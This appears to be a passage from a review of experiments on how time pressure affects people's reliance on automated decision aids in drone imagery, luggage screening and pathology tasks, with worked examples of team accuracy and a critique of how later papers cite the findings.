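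People change their behaviour in exactly the same way in both cases. But the better aid is right 19 times for every error, so even a small drop in c saves many answers. Losing half the corrections matters more with the poorer aid, which is right fewer than two times for every error.

The formula also gives the point at which hurrying stops helping. Time pressure changes team accuracy by

a × (fall in c) − (1 − a) × (fall in w)

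which in the example is 0.07a − 0.30(1 − a). This is zero when a is about 0.81, so these people gain from time pressure if their aid is right more than 81% of the time and lose if it is right less often. The figure has no general validity. A group that rarely overruled correct advice to begin with would need a much better aid before hurrying paid off.

A person who improves under time pressure may still score below the aid. To beat a 95% aid, a person has to overrule wrong advice more than 19 times as often as correct advice. In the example, time pressure raises this ratio from 6 to 10, so the hurried team still scores below 95%. With the 65% aid, a ratio of about 1.9 is enough, and the team beats the aid with or without time pressure, although it does worse when hurried. People who only copied an aid would match its score exactly, so if some of Rice and Keller's hurried participants really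 did beat theirs, they must still have been checking images and catching some of the aid's mistakes.

To look for a limit to the benefit, Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the target was to find. Time pressure helped less with easy targets than with difficult ones. The formula may explain why. When a target is easy to see, most people notice when the advice is wrong, and few overrule it when it is correct. Hurrying can therefore prevent very few unnecessary overrulings. If time pressure lowers c only from 0.02 to 0.01 and w from 0.90 to 0.70 (invented values again), accuracy with a 95% aid stays at about 97.6%.

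Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be a way to get people to use highly reliable aids properly. That would be risky in practice because an aid's accuracy may vary by type of target. A deadline that stops people overruling correct advice about guns could also stop them overruling wrong advice about a weapon the aid is less accurate at detecting.

### Other tasks with an aid and a deadline

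A later drone experiment gives some support to Rice's results. In *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017) had 24 students supervise a simulated drone. Software drew red boxes around what it classified as targets in the drone's pictures, and the students had either 5 or 10 seconds to accept or correct its selection. When the software was right 80% of the time, the students averaged 85.5% correct with 5 seconds and 77.8% with 10, so they were more accurate than the software only under the shorter limit. When it was right 40% of the time, they averaged 84.9% with 5 seconds and 86.0% with 10.

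These averages are imprecise because each run contained only ten picture locations and the students' scores varied widely. The time pressure may also have been mild, since students averaged less than 3 seconds per picture even when they had 10 seconds. If a student did nothing before the time ran out, the software's selection went through unchanged, so a short limit could increase agreement with the software without anyone deciding to follow it.

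Time pressure had the opposite effect in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*. Participants had to choose the best of several uninhabited vehicles for a mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. They used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. A hurried person can misjudge good advice as well as bad, so time pressure will not necessarily lower c.

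In all these tasks, people receive advice whether or not they want it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a task in which people had to ask for it. Participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions. They could make the assignments by hand or press a button for a computer-generated plan, which obeyed all the fixed rules but was usually not the best possible. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving participants a minute and a half to plan again.

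In Boussemart and colleagues' analysis of 16 people, the odds of making more calls to the automation were twice as high under high pressure as under low pressure (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The difference was not significant in the first three and a half minutes, when the two versions were equally demanding. Overall performance did not differ significantly either. Three sequences of actions, such as browsing the missiles, evaluating one and selecting it, together covered about 85% of what people did on the screen. These sequences were about as common under high pressure as under low pressure, so people called the automation more without clearly changing how they solved the problem.

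The shortage of time may not have caused the extra calls. The new orders made the existing plan obsolete, so participants had good reason to ask for another one even without a deadline. The study could have separated the two causes by giving some participants the new orders with plenty of time left.

Several participants told Boussemart and colleagues afterwards that they realised they should have used the automation after the new orders came, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others had refused to use it at all, because they did not know the algorithm and had heard that its plans were not optimal. The participant with the best score in the high-pressure version considered the automated plan good enough. He called for a new plan and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. Following a coloured circle on a luggage screen is the easiest thing to do, but having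 to remember to press a button can add to the work of someone who is already overwhelmed.

### Why people score below a good aid

A person who ignores an aid might score below it, but most people do take notice of its advice. Because the person and the aid make different mistakes, they should together be able to do better than either alone. To find out how much of this potential people use, Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants with seven rules for combining a person's judgement with an aid's.

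The table applies each rule to an invented person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time, and an aid with a d′ of 3, which is right 93% of the time. In the dot task, "present" means "orange." The last column shows how far each rule's predicted d′ was above or below the d′ participants reached with the aid.

| Rule | How the team decides | d′ in the example | Prediction minus actual d′ (Bartlett and McCarley) |
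|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both judges' evidence, with more weight for the more sensitive judge | 3.6 | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both judges' evidence equally | 3.5 | +0.92 |
| Ideal change of criterion | The person requires less evidence for the answer that the aid recommends | 3.3 | +0.69 |
| Either says "present" | Answers "absent" only if both judges do | 3.1 | +0.46 |
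| Best decides | The more sensitive judge decides every case | 3.0 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | The person gives way in 93% of disagreements | 2.9 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | The person gives way in half of the disagreements | 2.4 | −0.27 |

When the two judgments are weighted optimally, the team's d′ is the square root of the sum of the two squared values, here √(2² + 3²) = 3.6. This assumes that the person's mistakes and the aid's are unrelated. If both find the same images difficult, the team gains less.

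Participants fell between the coin flip and probability matching, which are the two least efficient rules. Both have the person give way in a fixed share of disagreements, whoever happens to be right. If the person is right with probability p when working alone and gives way in a share r of the disagreements, then

team accuracy = ra + (1 − r)p

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so the team can never be more accurate than its better member. In the example, choosing between the two answers by coin flip raises the person's accuracy from 84% to about 89%, still below the aid's 93%. The person can do better than the aid only by overruling it just when their own evidence is strong.

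Participants' scores looked like the result of giving way at random, but that does not prove they did so. Bartlett and McCarley also computed the response criterion, C, separately for each of the aid's two answers. An ideal user would have shifted to a C of −1.19 after the aid recommended "present" and +1.19 after "absent". Participants shifted in the right direction but only about half as far, to about −0.54 and +0.60. Neither rule predicts shifts of that size.

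Two explanations fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data about equally well. Participants may have shifted their criterion too little, in which case they overruled the aid mainly when their own evidence was strong. Or they may have deferred to the aid at random, with a probability that varied from person to person. The second explanation worked only if these probabilities were spread evenly from never to always, which Bartlett and McCarley considered implausible. They tentatively preferred the first explanation, which also agrees with earlier findings that people adjust their criterion too little when targets become more or less common.

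Better information and incentives made little difference. In two of the three experiments, the aid showed a number for the strength of its evidence, so participants could have followed it when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low. They did no better than people who saw only "blue" or "orange". Winning and losing points did not clearly help either. In a later experiment, Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal*, changed how the aid presented its judgements, also with little success. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid do. People therefore seem able to weigh a second opinion, and their difficulty may be related to getting it from a machine.

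Unlike the dot task, luggage screening involves searching. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) repeated the comparison with people looking for a knife in coloured X-ray images of luggage, helped by another 93%-reliable aid. Their performance was even less efficient than in the dot task and came closest to the coin flip. It stayed about the same across three experiments that varied when the advice appeared, how certain people were about what they were looking for and how common knives were. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) used a similar analysis and also found that people's performance was closest to the least efficient rules.

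Searching may make it harder to use an aid well. A person looking at dots has all the evidence in view, but a luggage screener who has seen nothing suspicious may have inspected only half the bag. If she treats having seen nothing as strong evidence against the aid's "threat" label, she will overrule a lot of correct advice.

### How much evidence it should take to overrule the aid

An ideal user of an aid would compare the strength of her own evidence with the aid's accuracy. If half of all bags contain a knife and the aid is right 93% of the time, both for bags with a knife and for bags without one, a "threat" label makes the odds of a knife 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. She should answer "absent" only if what she saw favours a harmless bag by more than 13 to 1. If the aid is right only 65% of the time, the odds after a "threat" label are 65 to 35, so evidence of about 2 to 1 is enough to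 justify overruling it.

Hurrying matters because it makes strong evidence rarer. The table shows a hypothetical screener whose sensitivity (d′) is 2 with ample time and 1 when she hurries. Without the aid, she would be right on 84% of bags with ample time and 69% when hurried. In every row she follows the ideal rule, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's.

| Aid's accuracy | Screener | Wrong advice overruled | Correct advice overruled | Team accuracy |
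|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | Ample time | 38% | 1% | 94.7% |
| 93% | Hurried | 2% | 0.1% | 93.0% |
| 65% | Ample time | 76% | 10% | 85.2% |
| 65% | Hurried | 45% | 13% | 72.3% |

A hurried screener using the 93% aid almost never gets strong enough evidence from her own look at the bag to justify overruling it, so she might as well follow it every time. With the 65% aid, she should still overrule nearly half of the wrong advice, so always following it would lower her accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

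An ideal user does worse with both aids when she is hurried, because more time would give her more evidence, which she knows how to weigh. Time pressure can therefore help only people who already misuse the aid. This fits Rice and Keller's finding that people with ample time scored below their reliable aid.

Bartlett and McCarley's participants shifted their criteria only about half as far as they should have. A screener who does the same, with a d′ of 2, the 93% aid and criteria of −0.55 and +0.55, overrules 6% of the correct advice instead of 1%, and her accuracy is 92.1%, slightly below the aid's. If a deadline makes her follow the aid every time, she gains about a percentage point. But if the deadline lowers her d′ to 1 and she keeps the same criteria, she overrules 15% of the correct advice and her accuracy drops to about 83%. A hurried person has to rely on the aid considerably more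 than before just to stay as accurate. Time pressure can therefore help in one experiment and hurt in another with an equally good aid, depending on how much further participants shift towards the aid.

A poor aid may help little, however people use it. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's discrimination. Even ideal use of a 60% aid would add only about half a percentage point to the accuracy of the invented screener with ample time.

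If time pressure helps only by stopping people from overruling the aid unnecessarily, the benefit might last after the pressure ends. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, tested this with 72 students and a 95%-reliable aid. Each student did two sessions of target detection, with time pressure in both, neither, only the first or only the second. Students who had hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they had to hurry again, and those given more time kept complying with the aid. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only 18 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between sessions. The students had also learned to comply with an aid that was almost always right, and the same habit would hurt their performance with one that was right only two times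 out of three.

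## What did the luggage screening experiments find?

Rice and Keller's drone results suggested that a deadline could improve decisions made with a reliable aid. Rieger and Manzey looked for the same benefit in two luggage screening experiments, published online in October 2020 and in print in 2022. Each participant screened X-ray images with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable aid or no aid. Everyone had 4.5 seconds to inspect some of the images and 9 seconds for the others. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the bag. In the other, it gave its advice after they had inspected the bag but before they made their final decision.

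Time pressure lowered performance with or without an aid in the experiment where the advice came first, but hurt only people without an aid in the experiment where the advice came last. It did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly scored lower than the aid did on its own. The gains that Rice and Keller reported for hurried people with a reliable aid therefore did not appear in luggage screening.

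It is hard to tell from these scores how much people relied on the aid. Suppose that hurrying lowers unaided accuracy from 90% to 80%, and that the aid is right 95% of the time. A person who follows the aid in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores 92.5% with ample time and 87.5% when hurried. This drop is half as large as it would be without the aid, even though the person follows the aid no more often when hurried. Their accuracy would still fall by the full ten points if they followed the aid in only one out of six disagreements when hurried, and would not fall at all if they followed it in five out of six.

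We cannot safely infer from this either that hurried people deferred less when the advice came first or that they deferred more when it came last. Two groups can lose different amounts without the difference being statistically significant. People who see the advice first may also search less because of it, which makes their own judgement worse. Their scores would then fall even though they were relying on the aid more, in the broad sense. Researchers need a record of what people inspected to separate these possibilities.

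### Five seconds or ten

The 2021 experiment by Rieger and colleagues, with its coloured circles and moving window, provides such a record. They recruited 48 novices and gave half of them 5 seconds per bag and the rest 10. Each person screened 240 bags, half with the aid and half without. The bags were cluttered, but any gun or knife was at an easy angle with little covering it. Participants saw their percentage of correct answers after every 60 bags. They got no feedback on individual bags, so they could discover the aid's false alarms only by searching.

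Rieger and colleagues excluded three people from the 5-second group who, in the second half of the experiment, either never responded or uncovered nothing before deciding. That left 21 people in the 5-second group and 24 in the 10-second group.

| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Without the aid | With the aid | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 83.7% | 88.3% | 86.3% | 85% |
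| Weapons missed | 6% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Harmless bags stopped | 14% | 18% | 13% | 17% | 27% |
| Response criterion, C | −0.244 | −0.048 | −0.101 | −0.204 | −0.564 |

The columns for the two time limits combine bags screened with and without the aid, and the columns for screening with and without the aid combine both time limits. The rounded miss and false alarm rates are calculated from the averages and differences that Rieger and colleagues report.

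Participants given 5 seconds missed about two and a half times as many weapons as those given 10 seconds, and they also stopped a few more harmless bags. Their sensitivity (d_a) was lower, at 1.96 compared with 2.81, and their criterion was more conservative.

The scoring rule may explain part of this change in criterion, because Rieger and colleagues counted a bag as "absent" when the countdown ran out. Participants were right on about 87% of all bags, but only 73.7% of trials had a correct response that could be used in the response-time analysis. That analysis left out one participant and some extreme times, but much of the gap probably came from harmless bags on which people let the countdown run out. One person in the 5-second group did this on every harmless bag.

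The deadline mainly shortened searches that found nothing, as the self-terminating model predicts. A correct "absent" response took about 6.5 seconds in the 10-second group and 4.0 seconds in the 5-second group. Correct "present" responses took about 3.1 seconds in the 10-second group and 2.4 seconds in the 5-second group.

The share of the display that people uncovered with the window is a more direct measure of their search. On average, they uncovered 47.2% when the bag was harmless and 27.2% when it held a weapon. The gap was 22.7 percentage points with 10 seconds and 16.8 with 5, because people with less time gave up sooner on harmless bags. The 5-second group made up some of the lost time by moving the window faster, uncovering about 13.8% of the display per second on harmless bags, compared with 9.3% in the 10-second group.

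When a bag contained a weapon, hurried people uncovered about as much of the display as unhurried people but missed more weapons. Rieger and colleagues think the hurried people tried to cover the same area in less time and so were more likely to overlook the weapon. If they uncovered the weapons but didn't notice them, this would differ from McCarley's 2009 experiment, in which hurried people recognised nearly as large a share of the weapons they looked at as unhurried people did.

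But the average area uncovered can be misleading. People stop early when they find a weapon and search for longer when they don't, so extra misses raise the average and could hide less thorough searching by hurried people. The averages also don't show whether the window ever passed over the weapons that people missed.

Hurried people also relied more on knowing where weapons usually appeared. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the picture. Participants detected 90.6% of the weapons in this quarter and 88.3% of those elsewhere. They also found weapons in this quarter about 0.4 seconds sooner and uncovered less of the bag. The accuracy advantage was 4.8 percentage points in the 5-second group and zero in the 10-second group. Hurried people probably started in the most likely quarter and sometimes ran out of time before they reached the rest of the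 bag.

### Effects of the aid on answers and searching

Participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), entirely because they stopped more harmless bags, about 17% with the aid and 13% without it. They missed about 10% of weapons in both conditions.

The extra false alarms are a sign of overreliance. The aid wrongly put a red circle on 8 of every 30 harmless bags. If the green circles had no effect on false alarms, participants must have stopped about 29% of the wrongly flagged bags. If the green circles prevented every false alarm on the other harmless bags, participants must have stopped about 65% of the wrongly flagged ones. Both figures are well above the 13% of harmless bags that people stopped without the aid. The true rate is probably between them, but Rieger and colleagues analysed answers by whether the bag held a weapon, not by how the aid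 labelled it.

The aid flagged 29 of every 30 weapons, yet participants missed as many weapons with it as without it. They must have let through at least about 7% of the weapons it correctly flagged, even if they also missed every weapon it failed to flag.

The experiment recorded participants as answering "absent" if they were still searching for the knife when time ran out, even if they believed the red circle. Participants could therefore follow a green circle by doing nothing, but had to press a key in time to follow a red one. This scoring made some people look less compliant than they were, probably more often in the 5-second group.

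The aid also changed how people searched. They uncovered more of the harmless bags than of the bags with a weapon, by 22.0 percentage points without the aid and 18.0 with it. They also spent longer on the harmless bags, by about 2.8 seconds without the aid and 2.3 with it. Rieger and colleagues attribute the smaller differences mainly to people ending their searches of harmless bags earlier when they had the aid. Since the same people worked under the same time limit with and without the aid, this change is evidence that they relied on it.

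The reduction in searching was modest, at four percentage points, or less than a tenth of the area people usually uncovered on a harmless bag. But the average reduction includes harmless bags with a red circle, which may have prompted people to search for longer, so the effect of a green circle alone could have been larger.

The aid's effects did not change detectably with the time limit. Rieger and colleagues found no significant interaction between the aid and time pressure for accuracy, sensitivity (p = 0.183), criterion (p = 0.580), response times or search amount. They concluded that the experiment gave no evidence that people depended more on the aid under greater time pressure.

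The search data are more informative here than a comparison of scores. If hurried people had relied much more on the green circles, the aid should have shortened their searches more than other people's. But with 21 people in one group and 24 in the other, Rieger and colleagues could easily have missed a modest difference.

The experiment was also unlikely to detect people following the aid when it missed a weapon. Each participant saw only two weapons marked with a green circle, both within the last few bags of a block, so the whole 5-second group saw only 42 such weapons. The single value of C for all aided bags could also hide some reliance, because following red circles and following green ones shift it in opposite directions.

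The three excluded participants were all in the 5-second group, and at least some of them may have been answering without looking at the bags. If they had the aid at the time, they could have been the people who relied on it most, but they could equally have been bored or tired. Another participant, whose data stayed in most of the analyses, never uncovered any part of a harmless bag while using the aid. An average reduction of a few percentage points can therefore include people who searched almost as usual and someone who didn't search harmless bags at all.

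### Mild pressure, easy bags and a mediocre aid

Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Rice's because the time pressure was milder than in the earlier studies, the task was fairly easy, and the aid was only moderately reliable. They argue that participants had good reason not to depend on it too much.

The argument about the aid's quality fits the 10-second group best. Those participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly and had a sensitivity of 2.81, compared with 85% and 2.59 for the aid alone. The 5-second group averaged 83.7% and 1.96, so the aid was better than that group at telling the two kinds of bag apart.

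Even an aid that is worse than the person can help if it makes mistakes on different bags. If we treat these sensitivity values as ordinary d′ values, a hurried participant and the aid could together have reached a sensitivity of about 3.2 with the optimal weighting that Bartlett and McCarley describe. But the aid made no significant difference to sensitivity.

The green circles were also more reliable than the red ones. In each block of 60 bags, 22 of the 23 green circles were correct (96%), compared with 29 of the 37 red ones (78%). The table shows what this means for a hypothetical screener who, working alone, catches 85% of weapons and clears 85% of harmless bags, close to the average in the 5-second group. The example assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's.

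| What the screener does | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Follows both circles | 3% | 27% | 85% |
| Accepts green, searches as usual after red | 18% | 4% | 89% |
| Accepts red, searches as usual after green | Under 1% | 38% | 81% |

The screener gets 85% of the bags right whether she ignores the aid or follows it every time. With an aid of this quality, a hurried group's overall accuracy is therefore almost no guide to how much it relied on the advice. The criterion and the search data are better evidence, since following both circles would sharply increase false alarms and leave little reason to search.

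For participants who wanted a high percentage of correct answers, doubting the red circles was sensible, but doubting the green ones was less so. A screener who accepts every green circle gains about four percentage points in accuracy and saves time. But she also misses three more weapons in every 100, which an airport might consider far worse than stopping some harmless bags.

Work with professional screeners also suggests that an aid's benefit depends on who uses it. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, summarises a comparison of three explosives detection systems for cabin baggage, in which a highly reliable system helped screeners detect more targets when their unaided performance was low. Huegli also reports that compliance depends on an aid's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct. The red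 circles had a positive predictive value of 78%, so some distrust was to be expected.

In the 2020 experiment, where the advice came first, time pressure lowered performance even among people who had a highly reliable aid, so a mediocre aid cannot explain that result. Rieger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it remained unclear how a more accurate aid would affect their results. The 2020 experiment suggests that accuracy alone is not enough to make time pressure beneficial.

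How easy the task was may have mattered more, because people who are right on 88% of bags without help make few errors for an aid to correct. But the bags were easy only for people with time to search them. The 5-second group missed about one weapon in seven, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The remaining possible explanation is the strength of the time pressure. The five-second limit clearly hurt performance, but people could still uncover a good part of a bag before answering. In Rice's experiments, the pressure may have been so strong that people had little choice except to follow the aid. This explanation fits both luggage papers, which used similar limits (4.5 seconds in the 2020 experiments and 5 seconds in 2021). It also implies that reliance may rise only when people can no longer inspect the image properly. A direct test would use the same bags and aid with a range of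 time limits, including some of only a second or two.

### How later papers cite the luggage experiments

Researchers have since cited the luggage work in support of opposite conclusions. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence on time pressure as conflicting. They cite Rice's drone work as evidence of increased dependence on automation, and Rieger and Manzey's two experiments as evidence of "reduced system reliance in time critical situations".

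In their abstract, Rieger and Manzey report how well people performed but do not mention any change in reliance under time pressure. The closest support for Rosbach and colleagues' reading comes from the experiment in which advice came first, where time pressure lowered performance even with the aid. This could mean that hurried people used the aid less, but searching less would also lower their scores. The experiment in which advice came last does not support this reading, because people with an aid kept up their performance under time pressure.

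In Rosbach and colleagues' own study, by contrast, pathology experts moved further towards the aid's estimates under time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), describes this as heightened reliance.

In their 2025 article on face matching, Hua and colleagues write that time pressure had a negative effect in luggage screening tasks, "with higher levels of automation reliance under higher time pressure". They give a separate reference for the claim about reliance, which may come from Rice's 2008 paper, also among their sources, that used drone images instead of luggage. If they meant Rieger and Manzey's experiments, the closest support is the experiment in which the advice came last.

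Even that support is weak, because hurried people make more mistakes of their own, so they disagree with a good aid more often and have more chances to switch to its answer. They can therefore change more answers without being more likely to switch in any given disagreement. Hua and colleagues make this point when they explain why their own participants changed more answers under time pressure.

Later in the article, they describe a luggage study in which time pressure hurt the performance of people working alone but not of people with an aid. This is accurate for the experiment in which advice came last, which is also closer to their own procedure. They leave out the experiment in which advice came first, where the aid did not protect performance from time pressure.

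In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) cite the same two experiments as a sign that time pressure may increase overreliance. They write that time pressure affected performance with and without an aid, which is true only when the advice came first. They add that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. That may well be overreliance, but it would be evidence that time pressure increases overreliance only if participants agreed with wrong advice more often at 4.5 seconds than at 9, a comparison Salatino and colleagues don't give.

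The researchers expected to find more overreliance under time pressure in their own experiment, in which 36 military cadets and officers decided whether to launch simulated drone attacks. They report that the rate of attacks depended on the type of scenario, and they report no effect of the time limit or the aid. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they were hurried and when they had the aid, but this doesn't show that they followed the aid's advice.

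In the 2021 experiment, people searched less of each bag when they had the aid, but the reduction was not detectably larger or smaller when they had less time. The experiment therefore supports neither increased nor reduced reliance under time pressure. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, and Salatino and colleagues do not cite it, although it recorded how much of each bag people inspected.

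Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in *Offloading Score* (May 2026) that there is "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. They cite seven works, including Rice's, Hua's and one from Rosbach's group, but neither of the two luggage papers. Those two papers found no clear increase, so "robust" is too strong.

Padmakumar and colleagues used the supposed effect to test a new measure of reliance. They record the n steps in which someone completes a task with an AI tool, estimate the m steps that an average person would need without it, and calculate the share saved:

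offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Forty experienced freelance developers built web applications with AI tools of their choice, half of them in one hour and half in four. Each developer's score was the proportion of steps saved, so taking 11 steps over something that would otherwise take 20 gave a score of 0.45. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The one-hour group also kept a larger share of AI-written code, 0.152 against 0.052, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

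Padmakumar and colleagues take the higher score in the one-hour group as evidence that their measure works, because they assume that hurried people rely more on tools. The same result cannot also be independent evidence for that assumption. Even if the measure is sound, the developers differed from the luggage participants in that they could save time by handing more of the work to the tool. The luggage participants saw the aid's label on every bag in the aided half of the experiment, and to check a red label they still had to find the weapon.

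## What did the medical experiments find?

Rieger and Manzey also combined time pressure with an aid in a medical task in *Understanding the impact of time pressure and automation support in a visual search task* (2024). According to Hua and colleagues, who summarise the results in their article on face matching, time pressure lowered the performance of people searching without help, and a highly reliable aid offset this loss. People with the aid still scored lower than the aid would have on its own. Hua and colleagues interpret one further result, that participants with the aid searched the X-rays less under higher time pressure, as a sign of increased reliance.

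A drop in searching would be better evidence of reliance than a change in scores, but the description fits two different results. The table gives invented figures for the share of an image that people search.

| Invented result | No aid, ample time | No aid, hurried | Aid, ample time | Aid, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 60% | 45% | 50% | 35% |
| Larger effect of the aid under pressure | 60% | 45% | 50% | 25% |

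In both rows, people search least when they are hurried and have the aid. In the top row, the aid reduces searching by ten percentage points at either time limit, so hurrying does not make people rely on it more. In the bottom row, the aid reduces searching by ten points with ample time and by twenty under pressure, and only this pattern would support Hua and colleagues' reading. The result of the 2021 luggage experiment was closer to the top row. Even that row is somewhat open to argument, since ten points is a sixth of 60% but more than a fifth of 45%.

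Hua and colleagues do not say which pattern Rieger and Manzey found. They also leave out the number of participants, the time limits and the aid's exact accuracy. The time limits matter most, because mild time pressure is one of the more likely reasons why reliance did not clearly rise in the luggage experiments. Rosbach and colleagues also cite the medical study in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* to support the claim that time pressure can make people follow recommendations uncritically, but they give no further details.

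### Looking for an E in a simulated mammogram

Medical search tasks in psychology laboratories can use letters instead of anatomical images. *A global and local perspective of interruption frequency* (Radović, Rieger and Manzey, 2022) describes one such task from the same laboratory. Each image contained ten white letters half hidden in random noise with the same statistical texture as a mammogram. Half the images had ten Fs, and the other half had nine Fs and one E. The E stood for a tumour and the Fs for harmless tissue that resembles one. Participants had up to ten seconds to say whether there was an E.

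The 150 participants were recruited through a university website and an online recruitment platform, and they needed no medical knowledge. They were right on 95.5% of the images without an E but 82.7% of those with one, so most of their errors were misses. Correct answers took an average of 2.1 seconds for "present" and 3.2 seconds for "absent". A ten-second limit therefore put little pressure on most people, and a countdown would have to be much shorter to change how they searched this kind of image.

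In this experiment, Radović and colleagues studied the effect of interruptions, which are common in hospitals. Participants had no aid. On some trials, the image disappeared partway through the search and participants had to classify three numbers as odd or even before it came back. On these trials, they detected 5 percentage points fewer of the Es, but did no worse on images without an E. Radović and colleagues suggest that people more or less started again after an interruption, but remembered having already searched and so gave up too soon.

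Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, measured how much participants searched in a similar task. The images were slightly blurred, and participants could pick out letters only by moving a small sharpening window over them with the mouse. One image in ten contained an E, and the frame around each set of four images changed colour when participants took too long.

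In Cymek's first experiment, people working alone sharpened about 89% of the image area but marked only about 40% of the Es. The letters were placed randomly, so these people must have sharpened most of the Es they missed. If Rieger and Manzey measured searching similarly, hurried people could have relied on the aid more than the amount they searched suggests.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

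Rosbach and colleagues tested medical staff on real tissue with a real aid. Their three papers are based on one experiment with 28 people, so they are not independent findings.

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before some genetic tests, because a test can miss a mutation if too little of the DNA comes from the tumour. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires at least 25% tumour cells. Counting the cells would be more accurate but would take too long, so pathologists usually judge by eye. This is difficult partly because cells differ in size, so tumour can cover most of an image and still account for a minority of the cells.

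Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, two were pathology residents and one was a non-physician who worked with pathology samples. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and colorectal tissue. Two weeks later they saw the same images again, with the aid's estimate beside each one. They could also display coloured dots showing which cells the aid had classed as tumour.

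Rosbach and colleagues used advice from a working aid rather than made-up advice, so the mistakes were realistic. They had trained the aid on images from only one of the three collections used in the study. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images, but its estimates for the others were substantially too high or too low.

In each round, participants judged ten images without a time limit and ten with a 10-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues first calculated that entering an estimate would take at least about seven seconds, but pilot participants found that too short. Ten seconds was the fastest pilot participant's average time per image, so the limit was probably tight for most people. After 7.5 seconds, the program blurred the image and the aid's display. This may have favoured the aid, because a single number is easier to remember than a field of cells. Participants could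 still answer after the countdown ended, so every image got an estimate.

The table shows the average distance between participants' estimates and the reference percentage for each image, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown | Increase under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 | 15.29 | 1.74 |
| With the aid | 11.74 | 12.23 | 0.49 |

Participants were more accurate with the aid, a statistically significant difference. Time pressure seems to have reduced their accuracy less when they had the aid, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.46), so the experiment does not establish that the aid lessened the effect of time pressure. As in the luggage experiments, a smaller loss of accuracy would not show that people relied on the aid more, because an aid offsets some of the extra errors they make under time pressure even when they follow it no more than before.

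The evidence that time pressure harmed unaided estimates is also weak. Rosbach and colleagues found no significant overall effect of the countdown (p = 0.19). For the unaided estimates alone, they got p = 0.045 with a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the expected direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Their overall analysis appears to have treated the four averages from each person as unrelated, which usually makes it harder to detect changes within a person. A modest effect of the countdown is therefore plausible but uncertain.

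Participants always had the aid in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Two weeks is long enough to forget most images, but participants may still have become better at using the percentage scale. A comparison group that repeated the task without the aid would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

### Equally many reversals, larger errors

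Rosbach and colleagues classified each percentage estimate by whether it reached the 25% needed for sequencing. They counted a case of automation bias when a participant's first estimate, made alone, was on the correct side of 25%, but the aid's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. They note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

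In another 29 cases, good advice moved a wrong judgement to the correct side of the 25% line. The aid reduced the average error, but among the judgements that changed sides to agree with it, more became wrong than became right. This can happen because most improvements do not cross the line. If a sample has 80% tumour cells and a pathologist's estimate moves from 60% to 70%, the error falls by ten points, but the yes-or-no judgement stays the same. If a sample has 30% and the estimate moves from 27% to 24%, the error grows by only three points, but the pathologist now wrongly considers the sample unsuitable for sequencing.

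Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, because there were only 67 changes. But they compare the 67 with all 560 estimates, including those where the aid and the pathologist agreed from the start. The 7% rate (38 of 560) has the same problem. Each image received 28 aided estimates, so if the aid was on the wrong side of 25% for four of the 20 images (an invented figure), wrong advice could have affected only 112 estimates, and the 38 would be about a third of those.

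Participants made 19 reversals among the 280 estimates in each condition, so the countdown did not change the number. But the average error in these cases was 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

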